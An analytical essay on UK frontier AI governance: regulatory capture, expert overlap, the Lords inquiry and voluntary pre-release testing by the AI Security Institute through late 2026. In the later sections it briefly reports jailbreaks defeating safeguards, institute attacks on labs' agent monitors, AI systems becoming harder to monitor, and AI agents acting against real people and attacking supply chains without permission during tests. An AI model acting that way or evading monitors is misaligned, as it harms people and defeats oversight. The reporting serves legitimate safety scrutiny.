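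| Published thresholds | Anthropic in 2023; 16 companies at Seoul | ARC Evals developed the idea | Fringe report doubted voluntary codes | Encouraged, not required |
| Outside audit | Some staff suggested it could be compulsory; companies promised to consider results "as appropriate" | ARC Evals wanted it as part of future rules | Fringe report wanted regulators able to demand information | Voluntary only |
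| Licensing | Altman in favour; some staff co-wrote a paper weighing it | Anderljung saw it as an option for the highest risks | Not in the open letter | No |
| Power to halt a release | Labs kept the decision | ARC Evals wanted enforceable restrictions in time | Fringe report wanted regulators able to enforce decisions | No |
| Prohibition or a general pause | The three main lab heads did not sign the pause letter | Future of Life Institute wanted a six-month pause | Not in the open letter | No |

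The last column shows that Britain adopted the instruments that depended on the labs' consent and none that did not. This appears to favour the labs, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed licensing. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable models and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety rules. Anderljung and colleagues cite the hearing in their discussion of licensing. Altman was in Downing Street eight days after the hearing, but Britain never introduced a licence.

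Altman may have meant his request sincerely. He may have wanted what Stigler would expect a market leader to want, a barrier to entry that would keep out smaller firms but not OpenAI. Or he may have thought that Congress was unlikely to act, so that he could make the company look responsible by asking and lose nothing. On the first two readings, OpenAI wanted something that Britain refused, which counts against the idea that Britain simply gave the labs what they wanted. The third reading doesn't count against that idea, but it needs evidence of what OpenAI was telling officials in private.

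OpenAI was content with the British alternative. The UK government named Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of its approach, along with start-ups and "many leading voices in academia and civil society", in the foreword to its response to the consultation on its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A company could consistently support licences for future models in Washington and voluntary tests of current ones in London, but it could also simply prefer the lighter rule wherever a government offered it.

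### Three explanations of the resemblance

Some evidence suggests that the labs captured the policy, which would mean that they pressed for it and ministers gave way. Officials showed the labs the October list before publishing it, and most of its items covered subjects on which companies had already made promises. Where researchers had proposed measures ranging from voluntary to compulsory, Britain stopped short of the compulsory ones.

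But officials routinely show a draft to the firms it describes, and the published list still contained demands that the labs had not met. The labs had also negotiated their July promises with the American government, so an item taken from those promises was not purely a lab's idea. Most importantly, nobody has produced a lab's request for a weaker text, or a stronger draft that officials abandoned after such a request. A matching list alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

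There is a good deal of direct evidence for a second explanation, that the documents look alike because the same few people wrote them. Seven people co-wrote both the May and the July papers, including Leung, who was then at OpenAI and joined the taskforce in October, and Anderljung, whose research centre advised on the government's list. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), had eight expert reviewers, including Bengio and Christiano, who had co-written the May paper, and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, who had co-written the July one. But the reviewers commented on the draft without endorsing the result, and they also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about talk of AI catastrophe.

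Christiano was involved at almost every stage. He had left OpenAI two years before he co-wrote the May paper. He also developed the idea of responsible scaling, advised Anthropic on its tests for self-copying, sat on the taskforce's board and reviewed the government's discussion paper. His work with both the labs and the government could have made their policies similar even if neither side influenced the other.

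Common authorship, as an explanation, still leaves some cause for concern. Thirteen of the people who wrote the May paper drew salaries from labs, and people who work together every day may come to share blind spots. The paper's writers tended to treat safety as a property of the model that a skilled tester can measure, whereas a trade union or a housing charity might have started with the employer or landlord who uses the model. This resembles Kwak's cultural capture, though it affected experts before it reached any official.

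The overlap among experts explains what British policy contained much better than why it was voluntary. Anderljung and colleagues thought that voluntary measures were unlikely to be enough, and ARC Evals agreed. Shevlane and colleagues did not go that far, but they listed compulsory audits among the options for policymakers. If ministers had simply followed these experts, they would probably have begun to prepare some binding rules, so something else must explain why they adopted the testing but not the legal requirements.

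The third explanation accounts for what the first two leave out. Ministers had decided against new legislation in the white paper of March 2023, before either paper appeared and before the taskforce existed. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told an audience at the Royal Society on 26 October that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and called this "a point of principle". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and proposed building the government's capacity to test models first. He repeated the argument at the summit and, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*, added that even the people developing AI were constantly surprised by what it could do.

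Once Britain had ruled out a statute, it had few ways to act on AI. It could test models if the companies agreed, publish advice and ask for promises, and it did all three. The white paper also left employers, lenders and hospitals without new AI rules, which makes it harder to see the decision not to legislate as a favour to three companies. Nor did the decision reflect a general dislike of regulating technology, because the same ministers were taking the Online Safety Act through Parliament.

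Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reports that Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary eventually. But he did not say in his October speech what kind of finding would justify them. His government was asking labs to state in advance which test results would make them stop, and it might usefully have set a similar threshold for legislation. Without one, the government could put off legislating for as long as suited the industry, even if the industry never asked for the delay.

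The second and third explanations are compatible and together explain most of what happened. A small group of experts supplied ministers with ideas, and ministers, who had already rejected legislation, used the ones that did not require it. Capture may have played a smaller role, either in bringing about the March decision or in keeping it in place. OpenAI's meeting with Sunak in February 2023 is weak evidence of lobbying on regulation, but it shows that at least one lab had access to him before that decision.

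### Evidence that would separate them

Four kinds of record would help to decide between these explanations, and the government holds most of them.

The most useful evidence would be the drafts of the October list from before and after the labs saw it. For example, an early draft might call on labs to let government testers examine every model before release, and the final version might call on them only to consider it. If the change followed a letter from a lab, the case for capture would be strong. If officials made it earlier, because the department's lawyers pointed out that no statute allowed them to insist, the third explanation would become more plausible. An early draft that closely followed ARC Evals' wording would support common authorship.

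Advice to ministers from the summer of 2023 would show whether officials ever proposed a statutory power to test models, and who objected. If nobody proposed one, the labs had no proposal to defeat. Records from before March 2023 would matter as much, because the third explanation treats the white paper as the government's own choice. If they showed that the labs had asked for the passage calling action on foundation models premature, the third explanation would no longer be distinct from the first.

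Researchers could compare the labs' private submissions with their leaders' public statements. If OpenAI privately urged the British government to adopt licensing, that would be hard to reconcile with capture. A private warning from OpenAI that licensing would drive investment abroad would suggest that Altman's public support for licensing was insincere, if the company gave it in the same month as his testimony.

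Disagreements provide the last kind of evidence. When the experts, the labs and the ministers all want the same thing, the outcome doesn't show whose wishes counted. The three explanations predict different results when the experts want compulsory audits and a lab refuses one, or when a new government says it intends to legislate. If the third explanation is right, policy should become stricter once ministers who favour a law take office. If testing stays voluntary after that, the decision of March 2023 is no longer enough to explain the policy.

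## The Lords inquiry and the case for hiring from the labs

Campaigners and journalists made most of the complaints about the taskforce's staff. The fullest official examination came from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, a cross-party group led by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell. It began an inquiry into large language models on 12 September 2023, five days after the taskforce published its list of advisers, and Hogarth was one of the first four witnesses.

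### The hearing of September 2023

Hogarth told the peers that his main objective was "state capacity", according to the transcript of the session, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). He took up another witness's comparison with in vitro fertilisation, which doctors first achieved in 1978 and Parliament regulated 12 years later. Britain had managed that well, he thought, because its universities and public bodies understood the science. In AI, leading researchers such as Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had left academia for start-ups that could raise money for computing power.

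As a result, the companies were testing their own products. Hogarth thought OpenAI had made an earnest effort to assess GPT-4 before releasing it, but he did not want the state to depend on companies "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase in public six weeks later. Hogarth had so far hired ten people with experience of frontier AI to test models for the government. He said private employers were offering such people ten times what the government could pay.

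Baroness Harding, who had run England's Covid-19 test-and-trace service, noted that the taskforce's board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and thought Hogarth was building a team from a single discipline. Mary Warnock, whose inquiry led to the fertility law, was a philosopher rather than a biologist. Hogarth answered that he would appoint more advisers, that the GP on the board could speak for patients, and that security had to come first because the possible harm was so large. He planned to spend most of the £100 million on expert AI researchers, and Harding remarked that it would pay for quite a lot of them.

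Neil Lawrence disputed the idea that the government had nobody to ask. He had been advising it for seven years, considered himself at the frontier, and felt "a little annoyed" to hear that expertise was lacking. He also thought £100 million was small compared with a public research budget of about £7 billion a year, and that ministers and the press had overlooked existing programmes on trustworthy and responsible AI. He wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work.

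Lawrence also argued from his years at Amazon that a central team of specialists absorbs new technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation. He said specialists who work alongside the people with the problem are more likely to build something useful. Britain had chosen a central team. Lawrence was not a neutral witness, because ministers had recently closed two advisory bodies on which he sat, but that does not weaken his objection.

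The other two witnesses were friendlier. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, agreed that most of the leading work was happening in industry and that the government therefore had to change its methods. Ben Brooks of Stability AI welcomed the taskforce and Hogarth's appointment, but wanted more public money for openly available models, which his company made. Hogarth still owned shares in Stability AI, on terms meant to stop him profiting personally. Neither he nor Brooks mentioned the shares at the hearing, although Stowell asked Hogarth how he was managing his conflicts of interest and urged him to make the arrangements public.

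### What the committee concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 witnesses and published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It was concerned about lobbying, groupthink, and officials who know too little about the technology and come to rely on a few private experts.

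This is a much looser idea than Carpenter and Moss's, whose definition requires intent. The committee wanted protection against "inadvertent" capture, which is closer to what Kwak describes. It was warning of a risk, not reporting that capture had happened. It said explicitly that nobody had suggested a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy.

Some of the warnings about regulatory capture came from people with money at stake, and may themselves have been a form of lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in light rules for them, told the committee that large AI businesses must not become a "government-protected cartel" because of speculative claims about risk. The peers wrote that the makers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them.

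The committee recommended that the department and the regulators should:

- measure how new policies and standards affect competition
- build structured challenge and outside criticism into their policy work
- give officials more technical training
- publish proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation

The peers accepted Hogarth's case for outside expertise and did not recommend hiring fewer people from industry. They wanted the government to disclose what kinds of safeguard it was arranging against conflicts of interest in senior AI appointments, and to confirm within six months that the safeguards were complete. They also asked for more secondments from companies, universities and civil society, and for ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers.

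They were less happy with his priorities. They concluded that ministers had moved too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". They thought a catastrophe that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain was unlikely within three years, but they could not rule it out and worried that nobody had agreed what the warning signs would be. They thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated, and that such a danger was highly likely not to emerge within a decade. Their more urgent concerns were discrimination and the use of AI to make cyber-attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation easier and cheaper.

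This complaint differed from that of the open letter before the Bletchley summit, whose signatories wanted workers and communities to have a say. The peers wanted some of that, but put more weight on computing power, skills and support for new companies, which much of the industry would have welcomed. But they went further than ministers on testing. They thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises for long and recommended compulsory tests for the riskiest models.

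The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, had already defended the shift towards safety. Asked about it on 28 November 2023, he suggested that safety and innovation might be "a false dichotomy", since people would adopt AI only if it deserved their trust, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He also told the committee ministers had closed the AI Council and the data ethics panel because they needed greater agility. In its public notice about the council, the government had given a different reason, that members' terms were running out.

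The government's formal reply conceded little on capture. In a covering letter of 17 April 2024, Donelan (2024) agreed with the peers about how much the technology would change. On capture, the government pointed to an existing rule, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*. Everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which officials then dealt with under an agreed process. Stowell (2024) responded on 2 May, the day the reply came out. She was disappointed that ministers had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards and told them that these must "go beyond declaring interests".

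She was right that the reply missed the point. The committee was worried about groupthink, and a declaration that a researcher owns shares in a lab can't reveal that everyone in the room learned to think about safety in the same few places. Donelan (2024) wrote back on 16 May that the government was pursuing a balanced strategy, and six days later Sunak called the general election that removed them both from office. When the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, a Labour minister, Lord Vallance, answered for the government (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024).

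### The expertise defence

Hogarth's evidence contains the best argument for the way Britain staffed its testing. Set out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing a frontier model takes rare skills.
2. Most of the people with those skills work at the labs or in research groups close to them.
3. A government that employs no such people has to believe what the companies tell it.
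4. By hiring them, the government therefore becomes more independent of the companies.

If the argument is sound, critics are wrong to judge the institute by how many former lab employees it has, because each one makes the state harder to mislead.

Some testing takes rare skills. Hogarth explained that to find out how much a model could help a hacker, testers need to know how to train it further and extend its abilities. Someone who only types questions into the finished product may badly underestimate it. But other tests need different knowledge. Brooks described an event in Las Vegas where researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour from models simply by sending them hundreds of thousands of messages. A microbiologist can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, and a discrimination lawyer can recognise unequal treatment, though neither may know how to train a model. The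 first premise supports hiring machine learning researchers, but not hiring them almost exclusively.

The committee asked ten regulators about their staff, and their replies help to show who else was available. Seven of the answers appear below, counted in full-time posts.

| Regulator | Data scientists | Specialists in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 82 | 1.5 |
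| Financial Conduct Authority | More than 75 | 3 in an AI lab |
| Ofcom (communications) | 60, including machine learning experts | 0 |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 9 | 0 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 2 | 1.5 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Not given | 9 |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |

These bodies had well over 200 data scientists between them, while Hogarth found one AI researcher in his department, so the state had more expertise than his finding suggests. But most of the Bank's data scientists worked on monetary policy or the supervision of banks, and a person who uses machine learning to forecast inflation may never have tried to break a language model's safeguards. Taking data scientists from the regulators would also have left them short of staff, when the white paper relied on them to oversee AI.

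Universities were a better alternative, and the taskforce did recruit from Oxford and Cambridge. But training a leading model cost about $100 million by Hogarth's estimate, so academics mostly had to study what companies chose to release. Academics were not always independent of the industry either. Lawrence had worked for Amazon, and his Cambridge chair is named after DeepMind. Open models have since spread, and anyone with enough computing power can study their inner workings, so these skills have become easier to learn outside a lab. The second premise was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now.

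The government gained experts such as Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief technology officer and chief scientist. Leung worked on AI governance at Oxford before she joined OpenAI, and in 2025 she also succeeded Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser. Irving had worked at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2018 he wrote a well-known paper with Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposing that two AI systems debate a question so that a human judge could spot flaws in each one's answer.

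Suppose a lab reports that its new model failed to break into a test computer in 97 of 100 attempts. A generalist official can check the percentage, while someone with Irving's background would ask how long each attempt lasted, which tools the model had, and whether three successes in 100 matter when an attacker can try 10,000 times. Such expertise makes the government more independent of the labs. But Irving and Leung also came from the small circle that wrote much of the early work on testing, and they may share its assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for. A critic could object to this even while accepting everything the defence claims about their skill.

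The difference in pay probably affects who applies. In 2025 the institute advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. Hogarth's ratio, a recruiter's estimate and not a survey, implies that a researcher who accepted £100,000 from the government might be turning down £1 million. Few people do that without a strong reason, and in this field the reason is often a fear of catastrophe. Low pay may have filled the institute with members of the safety community without any lobbying by a lab. Low pay also makes it unlikely that many joined to do the companies a favour, though it gives those who came from the companies a reason to go back.

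Despite the pay, the team grew from ten frontier specialists at the time of the hearing to a technical staff of more than 100. An institute that can recruit on that scale no longer needs to take whoever is willing to come. It could now hire the mixture of disciplines that Harding asked for in 2023, when Hogarth had the reasonable excuse of having been in the job for 11 weeks.

The third premise, that a government without experts must take the companies' word, is largely true but incomplete. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that regulators were short of both people who could carry out technical audits and powers to demand information from developers. An official without expertise might not be able to tell from a lab's results whether its tests were demanding, but even an expert sees only what the lab agrees to show unless the government can require more. The taskforce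 hired experts, while ministers postponed the powers to demand information.

The conclusion therefore holds for one kind of independence. Hiring from the labs made the government better at judging evidence about a model, but it did not guarantee access to the model, and it may have made officials less likely to question the labs' idea of safety. The committee's proposals for outside challenge would have partly addressed that last problem with few drawbacks and without requiring the institute to turn away good researchers.

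### The record of published findings

The institute's early results were harsher than one would expect if its staff were protecting their former employers. In May 2024 it reported that every model it had tested was highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. But it identified the models by colours instead of names, so no company had to answer for its own result. In December 2025 it said it had found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took its experts much longer on some newer models.

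Much of the institute's work never becomes public. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the institute found a large number of vulnerabilities that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with before release. The public gets a safer product, and the labs get skilled testing at the taxpayer's expense and a chance to fix faults before customers hear of them. The answer does not say how serious the faults were or whether the labs left any unrepaired, so it doesn't show whether the institute examines the labs strictly or acts more like a consultant to them.

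If the institute agreed with a lab's own rating of a model, that would be weak evidence of capture, because two competent testers should reach similar conclusions about the same model. Regularly agreeing with labs that their models were harmless would be more suspicious. Even a finding that a model is dangerously capable is not clearly bad for its maker, because it also advertises how powerful the product is. Findings that safeguards have failed are a better test of the institute's independence, and its reports of May 2024 and December 2025 both contained them.

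The institute has also reported its own failures, including an incident during its testing in July 2026. A body concerned only with its standing among the labs would have had good reason not to disclose the incident.

The stronger criticism concerns what the institute doesn't examine. An official had told the Lords inquiry that the institute would look at "societal harms" and bring in professional ethicists, and the committee asked it to develop ways of finding and reducing those harms. Ministers instead narrowed its focus when they renamed it. According to a statement of 24 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work would not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination",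 according to the version published by the UK Parliament.

So the peers had got part of what they wanted. The new remit gave more prominence to fraud and child abuse, which are present-day crimes, than the old talk of extinction had. But it left discrimination to other parts of the department, and the statement's main example of that work was the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The committee valued this scheme at £400,000, while the institute's present funding is £66 million a year. The department has other work on the safe adoption of AI, so these figures do not fully compare the two budgets, but they give some idea of the priorities.

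A narrower remit could suit the labs, as well as employers and lenders that use their models, because it would make official findings of unfair treatment less likely. No published document shows that a lab asked for the change, and ministers announced it, not the former lab staff at the institute. Those staff might have continued the work on bias if they had been able to choose, since the taskforce had demonstrated a model's class bias to the delegates at Bletchley. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator with most responsibility for that sort of unfairness, had told the Lords that it employed no data scientists and had little money to hire any.

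## Testing by consent: what the labs gave and withheld

The institute can examine an unreleased model only if the lab that built it agrees. The labs promised this access in June 2023 and again at Bletchley Park, but some were slow to give it. From late 2024 the institute published tests of new models it had access to before their release. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without first submitting it to the institute, and Politico reported that the White House had asked American labs to make British testers wait.

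### The promises of 2023

On 12 June 2023, less than three weeks after meeting the three lab heads in Downing Street, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The word "or" meant that the labs had not clearly promised access before release. A lab could claim to give priority access by letting officials use a model before other users on release day, when it would be too late to fix a danger before the public was exposed to it.

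At Bletchley Park on 2 November, Sunak was more definite about when models would be tested. In a video published with Perrigo's article, he announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The agreement covered more companies than the June pledge, and governments other than Britain's.

The agreement was vague about almost everything else. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how it differed from the June pledge, if at all. Nor did Sunak say whether governments would receive a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or could only send it questions through an interface. A tester who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it, while one who has only the interface depends on the lab for every answer.

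Neither the June pledge nor the Bletchley agreement set a date for the first test, a minimum period for testing or a penalty for refusing. The Bletchley agreement was stronger in one respect, because a lab that never shared a model before release would clearly be breaking it.

### From a slow start to regular tests

The institute (AISI) said on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. That month the Financial Times reported that the labs were still asking how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a risk. These were reasonable questions from companies about to give outsiders access to their most valuable products, but the companies should have had answers by then, three months after Bletchley.

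In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute access to their newest models before releasing them, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Meta's Nick Clegg told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

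Politico's findings are compatible with the institute's February report if the institute's early tests involved only one lab. They are the best evidence from this period that the labs, not ministers, decided how fast the policy took effect. The companies had received credit for an agreement that most of them were not yet carrying out. Their reasons seem to have differed. Clegg was close to refusing, while Clark was describing a practical problem. A months-old institute with two dozen researchers may well have been hard to work with.

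Anthropic changed its practice quickly. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the British institute had already tested the model and shared the results with its American counterpart. The two institutes had agreed in April to share access to models and test them jointly. AISI lists joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published on 19 November 2024, and of OpenAI's o1, published on 18 December.

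Joint testing partly met Clegg's objection, since a lab could deal with two governments in one exercise. It also made Britain's access look like part of an arrangement with the US government, which was an advantage as long as that government wanted Britain involved.

Over the next 18 months the labs allowed the institute to do more than they had promised in 2023. By September 2025 it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in their safeguards. That December it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft. In July 2026 AISI described attacking the internal monitors that frontier labs use to watch their AI agents, systems that nobody at Bletchley had publicly asked the labs to open to the British government.

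### What a lab decides when it grants access

"Access" can mean anything from a weekend using a model through a chat window to months examining its inner workings. In October 2023 the government listed the access it wanted, but the system is voluntary, so each lab negotiates its own terms. Those terms strongly affect what the institute can find.

The version testers receive matters because labs keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release. In November 2025 AISI published tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, a copy saved during its development. Using a snapshot lets testers start early, but the results may not hold for the finished product. If the lab makes the model better at hacking in the final fortnight, the institute's tests will understate that ability.

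Testing time matters more than it used to, because recent models work as agents on long tasks. AISI found in 2026 that raising an agent's computing budget changed how capable it appeared and how hard a task it could solve. Suppose a model fails to break into a network in every two-hour attempt but often succeeds in 20 hours. A tester with three days and a few machines might run only the short attempts and report that the network was safe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's models, including outsiders, had been given only days, when testers once had months.

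Testers also need to know whether a model's safeguards are on. Testing with them on measures how well the lab's product resists misuse, while testing with them off measures what the underlying model could do for someone who got past them. For example, a model might refuse 98 of 100 requests for help with a cyber-attack and answer the other two poorly, but answer 60 of the 100 well with its safeguards off. A tester who saw only the public version would learn that the safeguards mostly worked, but not how much help the model could give without them.

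The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, and warns that the results do not describe the models in public use. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Anthropic gave the institute a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, but the model still refused in 64% of the rounds of one experiment, so the institute had to calculate the model's success rate from the rest.

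The institute has not always named the models it tests. It kept them anonymous in May 2024 but named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that winter. In December 2026 it published results for a model it called DERWENT without naming the maker, as 凤凰网 reported. If DERWENT is still unreleased, the secrecy may protect a lab's launch plans, and an anonymous result is probably better than none. But outsiders cannot ask the company what it did about the result without knowing which company it is.

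A lab that disagrees with the institute can release its model anyway. Elon Musk said at Bletchley that he hoped for an independent referee who could watch the leading companies and at least sound the alarm, which is roughly what Britain got. The institute can tell the lab its concerns, warn ministers and, where its arrangements allow, publish its findings, but it then needs the same lab's permission to see the next model.

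AISI does not need a developer's consent to test open-weight models once they are released, because anyone can download them. In 2026 it tested two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind the closed models in hacking. Consent matters most for the strongest closed models, which the government most wants to examine.

### The withheld models of September 2026

The American government had begun to control who could use the newest models some months before it took an interest in British testing. In June 2026 it restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) described the effect as a ban on non-US nationals. The government later lifted the restrictions, but in July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported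 that the government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the government completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which it had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) explained that the model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners. The institute did not get access, although Anthropic had designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two fields in which the institute tests for dangerous abilities.

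Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release for the first time. If Politico's April 2024 report was right, Anthropic had also done so before it began sharing models with the institute.

Anthropic's announcement did not mention the institute. The company said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to partners at home and abroad. This suggests that Anthropic could not choose its partners alone, though the company did not say that Washington had forbidden British testing. The Cabinet Office told the press only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". In Britain, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*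 (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week.

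The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before the labs shared the models with partners. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and called it the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither company would comment, and the White House did not reply. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

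The official's reason makes some sense for Mythos 5.1. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a government may want to fix such flaws in its own computers before more people get access to the model, even people in an allied state. The reason is weaker for models that the companies had already launched, unless it concerned special versions with the safeguards removed.

OpenAI's conduct in early September is also hard to reconcile with a policy for "every new frontier model". Jones reported that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, days after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" rating for cyber capability, so Astra was hardly less sensitive than Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American agencies had finished with Astra first, or the White House asked OpenAI only later. The labs may also have had more discretion than the official implied, and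 Anthropic may have used it more cautiously.

Anthropic had reason to be cautious, because the American government had cut off the company's foreign customers in June and could do so again. It would lose some goodwill if Britain complained, but a quarrel with Washington might shut it out of most of the world market.

The institute's own troubles are another possible explanation. During one of its cyber tests, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and it resumed most of its work only at the end of September. Its later investigation concerned Mythos 5, the predecessor of the model that Anthropic withheld. A careful lab might have hesitated to give a tester in that position access to a model that was better at hacking, and the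 institute could not have run its most dangerous tests on the model anyway. But neither Anthropic nor either government has publicly given this as the reason.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so that American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account of the story in The Straits Times, noted that the administration's AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents. Neither the labs nor the White House immediately commented on the reversal.

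### The models tested since

The institute's publications show that access resumed, but they give more precise dates for the release of results than for the tests.

| Model | Maker | What is public about British access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Not submitted before its launch on 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested in the week of its release; first results published on 28 September |
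| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Anthropic and OpenAI | Reportedly held back before their launch on 22 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Tested with cyber safeguards off; results published on 1 December |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Pre-release version tested with safeguards off; results published on 2 December |
| DERWENT | Not disclosed | Results published on 2 December |

AISI's summary of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra does not include the dates of the tests or whether they came before release. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes its findings on Mythos 5.2 as coming from pre-deployment testing. Anthropic had therefore resumed early access, on generous terms, within about three months of withholding Mythos 5.1.

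This makes it less likely that Anthropic had wanted to escape British testing in September. If it had, it would have had little reason to give the institute the next and presumably stronger Mythos model, with its safeguards off, once the American government no longer objected. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic did what the American government wanted both times. If so, the institute's access to the most capable models depended on decisions by Anthropic and the American government.

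### The labs' leverage over the institute

Critics of voluntary testing had long expected a different problem, which was that a tester that needs a lab's permission might soften its findings to keep its access to future models, even if the lab never threatened to withdraw it.

AISI criticised OpenAI by name that autumn and apparently kept its access, which is some evidence against this. On 28 September the institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards disabled, which would have been difficult without OpenAI's help.

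A single case cannot settle the matter, and a displeased lab could respond less visibly than by refusing access. It could allow five days of testing instead of ten, or supply an older version of the model, and outsiders would still see a published evaluation. The terms of access for each test would reveal more than the number of tests. The institute could start every report by listing the version tested, the days allowed, the safeguards removed and any changes the lab requested before publication.

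By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the slow start of 2024 is better evidence of industry influence than the events of 2026. In 2024 companies that had promised access did not provide it, and at least one said it preferred to deal with another government. This was deliberate and weakened the outside check that Sunak had promised, but it lasted only months before most of those labs started to cooperate. In September 2026 the pressure reportedly came from the White House, not the industry, so regulatory capture explains little of it. The labs share some responsibility, since they apparently received only a request and there is no public sign that either lab resisted it.

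### Whether a law would have secured more

Supporters of the voluntary system can argue that it gave Britain more than a statute would have. It was quicker. The institute was testing unreleased models three months after Bletchley, while the Online Safety Act took more than four years to go from white paper to law. The labs also gave deeper access as the work went on. Parliament could have ordered them in 2023 to submit their models, but it is unlikely to have thought of demanding the right to attack their internal monitors. Engineers who want a tester's advice will also volunteer information that company lawyers would leave out of a response to a legal demand.

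The argument is plausible, but it assumes that a law would have replaced cooperation. Banks talk to their supervisors informally every day, partly because they know the supervisors have formal powers. A legal minimum, such as ten days with each new model, would not have stopped Anthropic from offering the institute more. The voluntary system also failed to give Britain access to a model that was built for cybersecurity and biology and had relaxed safeguards. If access can disappear for a model like that, regular testing of less risky ones is less reassuring than it seems.

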